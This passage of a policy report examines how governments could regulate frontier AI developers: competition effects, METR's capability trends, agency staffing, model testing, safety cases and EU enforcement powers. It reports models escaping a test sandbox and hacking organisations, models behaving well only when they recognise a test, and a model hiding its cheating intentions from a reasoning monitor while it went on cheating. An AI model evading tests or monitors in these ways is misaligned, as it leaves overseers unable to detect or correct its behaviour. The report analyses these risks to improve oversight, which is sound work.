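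Good safety rules can have this effect too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that, under US drug regulation, proving a drug safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. This does not show that large drug companies designed the rules for this purpose, or that patients would be better off without them.

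There is limited evidence that AI developers are seeking such rules. Only three interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of these thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, says that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It identifies a greater risk from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and universities. Under tripartism, some of these groups might seek the public-interest seat to protect their members from competition.

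Leading companies do not agree on regulation either. Zuckerberg reportedly argued against a national regulator, but the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft had praised a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry body to oversee frontier AI. They could be concerned about safety, trying to avoid stricter rules or hoping to burden smaller competitors. Public statements cannot show which, but the details of the rules they ask for might. A company that mainly wants to reduce danger has little reason to insist that tiny developers of harmless models pay for the same tests it does.

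Legislators can reduce the danger by limiting costly duties to the largest developers, as California and New York have done in requiring them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Stigler's own data show that regulation can favour small firms. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. But an exemption based on size alone would also cover a small company whose model can give serious help with a biological weapon. Legislators could instead exempt developers of less capable models, and let small developers comment on proposed tests before the tests become compulsory.

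## How AI development differs from industries regulated before

An exemption for less capable AI models works only if officials keep deciding which models qualify, and that can change within months. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines seldom have this problem. Researchers still borrow ideas from all three industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys their work and describes it as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. One idea from nuclear regulation would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below predetermined thresholds.

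### Nuclear power, aviation, medicines and AI

Strict rules in the older industries often followed disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that medicines needed approval before sale only after a drug disaster killed over 100 people in 1937. Thalidomide later left over 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), and governments began to demand proof that medicines worked. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders in the United States supported the first compulsory certification in 1926 because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards, but much tighter standards came only after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

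The table compares these industries with frontier AI. Its figure for model updates comes from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball.

| | Nuclear power | Civil aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of product change | Slow; the US regulator has 18 months to decide on one new reactor | Slow; Boeing still builds versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967 | An approved drug keeps its composition | Near-weekly updates; the length of task that models can do doubles about every four months |
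| Record of past failures | Few severe accidents; Fukushima displaced about 150,000 people | Decades of crash statistics; safety has improved over 1,000-fold | Over 100 deaths in 1937; over 10,000 babies harmed by thalidomide | Several hacks by AI agents in 2026; no long run of accident figures |
| Agreed safety tests | Safety analysis, radiation limits | Airworthiness certification | Clinical trials | None yet |
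| Number of firms | Few reactor designers, more operators | Two main makers of large airliners, hundreds of airlines | Many, including small start-ups | A handful at the frontier |
| Mobility of the product | The plant stays where it is | Crosses borders, but regulators can ground it | Ships worldwide in batches that makers can recall | Anyone with the file can copy it in seconds |
| The state's own need for it | Electricity; the US wants 400 gigawatts by 2050, up from about 100 | Transport and trade | Public health | Economic growth, intelligence and military power |

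### The pace of change

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the best-known measure of how fast AI models improve. It gives models tasks that people have also done and scores each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

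2^(t/d)

If a rule or hiring round takes a year, the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles three times before it is finished, an eightfold increase. Officials who start when models can manage two-hour tasks finish when models can manage tasks that take two working days.

The doubling time is fairly robust within METR's own tests. In January, METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on an earlier set of tasks. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error either way would mean annual growth of about 7 to 10 times.

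The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so officials' estimates of when models will reach a given level could be off by about five months in either direction.

A more serious concern is that such tests may not resemble real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that between June and October, the length of real tasks that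 OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. In March the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at this low level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. The next table applies both doubling times to some real government and review processes and to a one-year hiring round.

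| Process | Time taken | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Hiring round (assumed) | 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| US deadline for deciding on a new reactor | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption | About 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |

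The last row projects today's pace over the time another law as slow as the AI Act would take. The Indian Express reports that the EU proposed the Act in early 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and adopted it in 2024. Even at the slower doubling time, the systems such a law governed would be very different from those that existed when it was written.

Being able to complete tasks eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous, and some rules stay useful longer than others. Most respondents in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade. One respondent objected that regulation sets out the values and expectations that technology has to meet. A duty to report serious incidents sets such an expectation and should remain useful for years.

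Numerical thresholds become outdated much faster. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can now also improve a model by using more compute when it runs. Ball adds that thresholds set before this change would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. He also expects a fixed threshold to eventually cover small firms as ordinary models reach it. Legislators could put the duty in the statute and let the agency revise the threshold and the tests.

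### What makes enforcement harder

Aviation regulators can use crash records to check whether they have set a safety threshold in the right place, but AI regulators have no comparable record. Even experts with the same confidential data can disagree, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This kind of disagreement would make such a threshold harder for an agency to defend in court.

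In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that tests before release can work at all. He argues that a medicine is a single product with a known composition, while a model has too many uses and changes too quickly. This is a good reason to distrust a general certificate of safety, but a weaker objection to a narrow test, such as whether a model gives serious help with a biological weapon.

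Risks can also arise before a developer releases anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that an American manufacturer needs a certificate before it flies a test aircraft, and that the builder of a test reactor must first file a safety analysis and a security plan. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, generally exempts research and testing before release. Yet an unreleased model, unlike a test aircraft, can already do useful work for its developer. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. A regulator that waits for release would have missed the models behind this acceleration, which were unreleased according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

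A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A regulator can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, but it cannot recall copied weights. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove the model's safeguards with very little compute.

The companies can also spend far more than the officials who oversee them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, a unit of 40 people, about the size of the European Commission's AI safety unit, would spend $24 million a year on top of salaries. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, which widens its advantage. Ball thinks officials will need frontier AI to oversee frontier AI, but government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology.

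When states are rivals, a country loses more by restraining AI development. Koonin argues that if a country accepts binding limits and its adversaries do not, it gives up military and intelligence advantages as well as income. French President Emmanuel Macron has warned that Europe could end up with the best regulations in the world but nothing to regulate.

However, how much restraint slows a developer depends on the rule. A developer can keep training its next model during a six-week test before release, but it would lose real progress if it had to halt training for six weeks. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by about 27% in that period. Governments will therefore find releases easiest to regulate, even though some risks arise before release.

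Koonin adds that voters would not tolerate limits on AI development for long, because the limits would mean giving up better diagnostics and faster drug discovery. Voters have tolerated a similar sacrifice for decades, under rules that make patients wait for new medicines to go through clinical trials. But delaying a drug, unlike limiting AI development, does not risk giving a rival country a military advantage.

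### What makes enforcement easier

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials can know who all of them are, whereas China's mine inspectors had thousands of sites to watch. Koonin counts dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions working on frontier AI, but most of these do not train the most capable models.

Frontier training also needs scarce chips and large data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that these requirements make training detectable and put it beyond the means of almost all companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 computing operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. According to the paper, another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030.

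Koonin argues that officials could not detect training, because nobody outside could tell a 70-billion-parameter model training on rented computers from a weather forecast. But a model of that size is small by frontier standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the run would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of what GPT-4 took. Inspectors could easily miss a run of that size and still notice one that was thousands of times larger.

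Small training runs can achieve more over time, though. Ball expects a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, if inspectors can spot only runs that cost at least a hundredth as much as today's largest, somebody could reproduce today's frontier model undetected in about two years. Watching data centres would therefore give officials early warning of new dangers but would not contain them permanently.

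Software can also log its own use in great detail. OpenAI, for example, reports that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them. At the Liushenyu coal mine, by contrast, rescuers could not rely on the company's blueprints. A regulator could require developers to keep logs and check them against data-centre bills, which would make false records harder to maintain. This works only for models on computers that the developer controls or rents. When others run published weights on their own machines, the developer often cannot monitor that use.

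### Testing Ball's claim against 2026

Ball argues that the small number of firms makes frontier AI "relatively legible to the law" without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. He would regulate the firm instead of the individual model, so that the rules also cover models for internal use. This would also avoid redefining "frontier model" every few months.

The incidents of 2026 show that officials can know who the developers are without knowing what the developers are doing. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, officials knew which developer to question, but it was unclear how the EU's AI Act applied because the breach happened during testing. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan learned in April that Anthropic's Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, and she learned it from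 Anthropic. She and a Republican colleague quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later, mostly for lack of political will, it had not come to a vote, even after reports that models from three companies had hacked other organisations.

METR's investigation is better evidence for Ball's position. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and interviews, and within 11 weeks they had estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. A government that repeated this at five developers every four months would need 15 investigations a year, or 165 weeks of work, which four teams could manage. The teams would answer only one question about each company, and experts of this kind are scarce, but four teams is a small organisation compared with a nuclear regulator.

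METR depended on Anthropic's permission, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

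A state agency with a legal right to the evidence could see it without permission, but might have the same reason not to publish it. Ball is probably right that the state can understand a few firms without a large bureaucracy, but it needs legal access and people who can interpret what they find.

### Which differences could change

Model weights will always be easy to copy, and a general-purpose model will always have more uses than officials can test. Rivalry between states could end, but no government can end it alone. Koonin expects countries to abandon agreements on AI when the costs become visible, as he thinks they have with climate agreements.

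Legislators could close the gap in oversight before release much sooner by adapting the rules for test aircraft and test reactors. Requiring developers to report near misses, as nuclear plants and airlines do, could also help make up for the lack of accident figures without a disaster. Over several years, regulators would learn which test results are associated with real failures, though each new generation of models might fail in ways that the older reports did not cover.

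The features that help enforcement may weaken in the meantime. As today's capabilities take fewer chips to reproduce, more companies will be able to build them, even if the newest models still come from a few large developers. Development may also speed up. McCandlish says METR thinks that it could, by default, accelerate further at Anthropic. A duty to report large training runs and keep logs would be easiest to introduce now, while it would apply to only a few companies, all already known to officials.

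## Staff, access and testing

A duty to report training runs and keep logs is of little use unless officials can check what developers send them. Checking takes skilled staff, secure computing, access to models and internal records, and sound tests. The European Commission's AI Office does this work for the EU and enforces the AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but is not a regulator. The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026.

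### Skilled staff

An agency without engineers can collect a developer's test reports but cannot tell how hard the tests were. If it also lacks people to follow up, it may not even carry out its legal duties.

American agencies had this problem with AI duties far easier than inspecting a developer's software. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho audited how far the federal government had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI, which mostly required agencies to plan and to describe their own software. Using public information, they could verify fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements as implemented. Nearly half of the agencies, including some that clearly used machine learning, had not published an inventory of their AI uses. Agencies may have done some of the missing work without publishing it, and the audit is now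 several years old.

Reports differ on how many people in the EU's AI Office work on the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 in late July. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The New York Times reported about 40 in September (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

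Steady hiring cannot explain the difference, because Virkkunen gave the highest figure before the Office's enforcement powers began in August. The counts may treat vacancies and temporary staff differently, or some people may have left. "About 40" is the safer figure because it is close to the official one. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people in total. The compliance unit therefore has between 30 and 35 on either count. The rest of the Office's 125 to 140 staff work in other units.

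The European Commission (2026) plans to fill about 40 more contract posts during 2027, mainly in these two units, which would bring them to about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Applications for the new posts closed on 8 September 2026, so a specialist who starts at the end of 2027 will have applied more than 15 months earlier.

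Pay is one reason for the shortage. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn over $1 million. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Commission faces pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

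Britain avoided some of these obstacles. AISI can pay more than the civil service usually does and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its recruits included senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at least two people had left the EU's AI Office for AISI that year. AISI can't have matched a frontier developer's pay for any of these recruits, so government jobs can attract experts for other reasons. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes its appeal to its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy.

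Outside experts can fill some gaps. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can tell officials which test to run or whether a finding is plausible, but the Office needs its own staff to run the test and spend months following up on the results.

### The American centre and the White House

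CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each CAISSI specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office expenses, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and no computing.

The British government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over three years, for example, this would add £40 million a year.

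CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, took over as acting director. An acting director who also runs a large institute has less time to defend the centre's budget or argue with a developer over access.

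By August the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is still testing thoroughly or whether somebody has softened its conclusions. Some joint work still appears, such as a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October.

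The White House has taken a larger part in running CAISSI. In October, CNA, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

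Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, but the White House answers directly to a president who opposes strict regulation. His advisers would be the first to see a bad result about a leading American company, and the centre no longer publishes results that would reveal whether its findings had been changed.

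Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a finding does little good if nobody with authority reads it. AISI's job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* lists "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office, as an advantage. But AISI also has a much larger budget than the centre, and it publishes test results, which makes interference by ministers easier to notice.

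The halt in publication came before the new reporting line, so the reporting line did not cause it. White House officials may still have influenced the halt, since a senior Commerce official told The Information that Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. No public evidence shows that either of them changed a finding.

The arrangement has not given the centre stable leadership either. In November, Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job and Davies had them. As a better-qualified supervisor, Davies could help CAISSI, but she also owes her position to the President.

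The table compares the three bodies, using the latest figures above where they exist.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 125 to 140, about 40 in the safety unit | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 technical | Small; no permanent director |
| Budget | €46.5 million at its start | About $80 million a year, before the new £120 million | $10 million a year |
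| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements | Can exceed usual civil-service pay | Federal government pay |
| Access to models | Legal right since August 2026 | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Independence | Part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI | Part of the government; publishes results | Part of Commerce; senior staff report to the White House |

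None of the three has the legal protection of Japan's nuclear commissioners. The EU has the strongest right to information but a small technical team. Britain has more testers but no equivalent right. In October Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office both staff and operational independence, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

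### Secure computing

Testers can run a model on the developer's computers or on their own. Using the developer's is cheaper, but the developer may be able to see the test questions and could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The testers must also trust that the model they are testing is the one the developer plans to release.

An agency that runs the model itself can keep its questions secret and repeat a test whenever it likes. To do this, it needs enough chips and good enough security to protect the model's weights, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. A developer has good reason to withhold its weights from an agency with poor security, so an agency without secure computing will find it hard to test independently, even with excellent staff.

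Thorough tests also use a lot of computing. Suppose testers want to show that a model takes some dangerous action in fewer than 1% of attempts. If they never see the action in n independent attempts, the chance of this result from a model with a true rate of 1% is

0.99^n

If a model takes a dangerous action in 1% of attempts, testers need 299 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If each attempt is a long task that costs $1,000 to run, testing one model for one dangerous action costs $299,000. CAISSI's whole annual budget would cover 33 such tests, with nothing left for staff. With only ten attempts, even a model that takes the action a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of never taking it during the test.

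Governments can ask AI companies for free use of their models, but accepting it makes a government dependent on those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the government is putting in £100 million. The laboratory will not regulate either company, so the arrangement may be harmless. But an enforcement agency that relied on similar gifts could lose much of its capacity just after angering a donor.

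### Access to models and internal records

Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off and, if the model acts on its own, a record of what it does at each step.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking might conclude that the agent succeeded. The full record could show that it made a huge mistake on the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to the wrong website.

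Testing a public product would not show whether the developer ran ten tests and reported only the nine that went well, or used a powerful model internally for months before offering it to customers. Officials therefore need to see the full list of tests and the logs of internal use. They may also need to interview the engineers, which the European Commission can do during investigations, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

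In the United States, an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to submit their models voluntarily before release, as Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump* reports. A company can therefore decline when it expects a bad result.

The EU has had a legal right to request access since August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, covering security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

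Even a legal right to test a model may not be enough when the developer is abroad. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. An American company that sells in Europe can be bound by EU orders, but it must also obey the US government. The EU could threaten to keep a model off its market until officials have tested it, but that would not help them examine a model that the company does not plan to sell in Europe.

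### What a test result supports

Some tests measure knowledge. DualChem, a test from Scale AI and CAISSI, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

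With 600 questions, chance alone would usually shift the best score by less than four percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how much a model with that score would help someone make a chemical weapon. That person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that answers 67% of the questions might get the one decisive step wrong. To measure the model's help, researchers would need to compare people working with and without it.

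DualChem also examined whether models declined risky questions. The models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and they did not refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell. This finding is more useful to a regulator than the accuracy score because it suggests a specific fault that a developer could fix. However, Scale's business is building evaluations, so an agency should repeat the work before relying on it in a dispute.

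Other tests measure what a model can do over many steps. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic gave AISI access by agreement, since no British law required it to. AISI's staff first set the model separate hacking challenges, and it solved 73% of the expert-level ones. They then asked it to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack, which they estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

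The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI published these figures but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A regulator could conclude from a single success that the model was able to carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help. If a rule required extra security for any model with that ability, this finding would trigger it, and the developer could not reasonably object that the other seven attempts had failed.

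If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using the usual 95% confidence range. A rule that allowed a success rate of up to 20% would therefore leave the regulator and the developer arguing over whether the model complied. More attempts would narrow the range but require more computing.

The test also measured what the model could do when told to attack, so it is weak evidence of whether safeguards would stop a customer who asked for the same thing, and it does not show how often the model would attack a network without being told to. A regulator would need separate tests for each. If the model had failed in April, that would not have proved it lacked the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time.

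### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model may recognise a test from invented company names, an unusually tidy set of files or a question that resembles a published benchmark.

Suppose that a model would misbehave in a share b of real situations, that it recognises a share r of tests, and that it always behaves well when it recognises one. The rate of misbehaviour that testers see is then

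b × (1 − r)

If b is 20% and r is 80%, testers see misbehaviour in only 4% of attempts, so a regulator with a 5% limit would approve the model. Running more attempts would measure the 4% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 20%.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying real working environments. They can also check their results against logs of real use, if the developer gives them access. A large difference would suggest that the tests are misleading, though it could also arise because people use models for different things than testers do.

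Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can read it for signs that a model suspects a test or is planning to cheat. This reasoning has helped evaluators catch misconduct that was not apparent in the final answer. It is useful only as long as it reflects what leads to the model's actions.

Training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it intended to. When they penalised it for writing this, it learned to leave the intention out but continued to cheat. A developer could cause this without meaning to deceive anyone, by training its model to write more acceptable reasoning.

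A regulator who reads a harmless-looking record of a model's reasoning needs to know how the developer trained the model. The regulator could require developers to disclose any training that rewarded or punished the content of the reasoning. Officials could check these disclosures only if they had access to training records and had someone who understood them.

### Safety cases

No single test can establish whether a model is safe, so a regulator could ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Regulators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades.

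For the biological weapons rule, the main claim might be that releasing the model would not give anyone serious help in making a weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its safeguards would stop people from extracting it. The second argument also requires the developer to show that skilled attackers failed to break the safeguards, that it would notice a new method of attack, and that it could respond before much harm was done. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results, monitoring records or a trial of the response plan.

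A safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer. Under an ordinary testing rule, officials have to find a danger before they can object, so an agency with few testers will approve most models. If the developer must first argue that its model is safe, a missing argument counts against release. The developer has to pay for the evidence, and officials do not have to invent every test themselves. A safety case can also be adapted to new models faster than a fixed list of tests in a regulation.

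The regulator needs people who can find the weak step in a developer's safety argument. A developer might show that 50 attackers failed to break its safeguards, for example, but an expert would ask how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and whether they could use another AI model. If they were amateurs with an afternoon each, their failure would be weak evidence that the safeguards could withstand a determined team with a month.

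In 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, while a consultancy advised the defence ministry. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers that careful work would have revealed. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

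An AI agency could fall into the same habit, especially if a refusal would delay a product the government wanted. To guard against this, it could assign a few experts to argue against each safety case and publish their objections, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It could also reject cases that are too long to check, since a small team can examine a 50-page argument properly but might only skim one of 2,000 pages.

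### Using AI to read the evidence

Agencies might use AI to process long documents and large volumes of logs. The legal scholar Nick Caputo makes a general case for using AI in bureaucracy, which he describes as society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering at scale. He argues that AI could improve each of these functions and make agencies easier for outsiders to scrutinise.

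Using AI to read developers' records might save officials a lot of work. Suppose a developer hands over records of 100,000 agent runs, 100 of which contain a breach. If an official needs 15 minutes to read each record, reading them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person. An AI reader that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would produce 1,089 flags, which one official could check in about seven weeks. Most of the flags would be false, but the official would find 90 of the 100 breaches.

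The economist James Broughel doubts that better tools would lead to better decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel 2026), he argues that Caputo describes what agencies could produce but leaves out their officials' incentives. If those incentives stay the same, an agency may use AI to write more convincing justifications for decisions it has already made, which Broughel calls "scrutability theater".

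He also expects AI to make some of the information agencies receive less reliable. American agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and a detailed comment used to suggest that its sender knew the subject and cared about the outcome. AI lets people produce such comments with little effort. Even before that, investigators in New York found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. If agencies respond by ignoring comments, people with real knowledge will stop writing them.

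A developer could likewise use its own models to fill a safety case with thousands of pages of plausible argument, and the regulator's AI summary might not reveal that a crucial test was missing. The regulator could reduce this risk by testing the most important claims itself and by asking for raw logs and test results, which are harder to invent consistently than prose.

Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee the agencies. This depends on the agencies releasing their reasoning and evidence. At present, even an outside group with excellent AI tools for reading documents would have no new CAISSI safety reports to examine.

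Broughel's objection is strongest where officials lack the will to act. Japan's nuclear regulator knew about the tsunami danger for years before Fukushima, and faster software would not have made it write a rule. The objection is weaker for an agency that wants to investigate but has too few people to read the records, as may be true of the EU's AI Office. AI could help such an agency a good deal without changing anyone's incentives.

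The agency would probably have to rent its AI reader from one of the companies it regulates. The reader might share the blind spots of the model it is checking, and the company that rents it out might learn what the agency is looking for. The agency could reduce both risks by using models from two rival developers and running them on its own computers where possible.

Officials would also have to check how many breaches the AI reader misses. In the example, the 98,911 runs it does not flag include ten breaches. An official who reread 1,000 of these runs at random would probably find none of the ten and might conclude that the reader misses nothing. It would be better to plant 200 known breaches in the records and count how many the reader finds. Whoever writes these has to know what a realistic breach looks like, so even an agency with a very good AI reader needs its own experts.

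## Legal powers and penalties

An agency whose experts have found a problem also needs the legal power to make the company fix it. The European Union has the widest such powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to act through its AI Office to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, order changes and fine its developer.

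### From a request to a fine

Every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm ("models with systemic risk" in the AI Act) must also search for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission has to discover a breach and then act on it.

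The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks can correct an honest mistake quickly, but they also give a stalling company more time.

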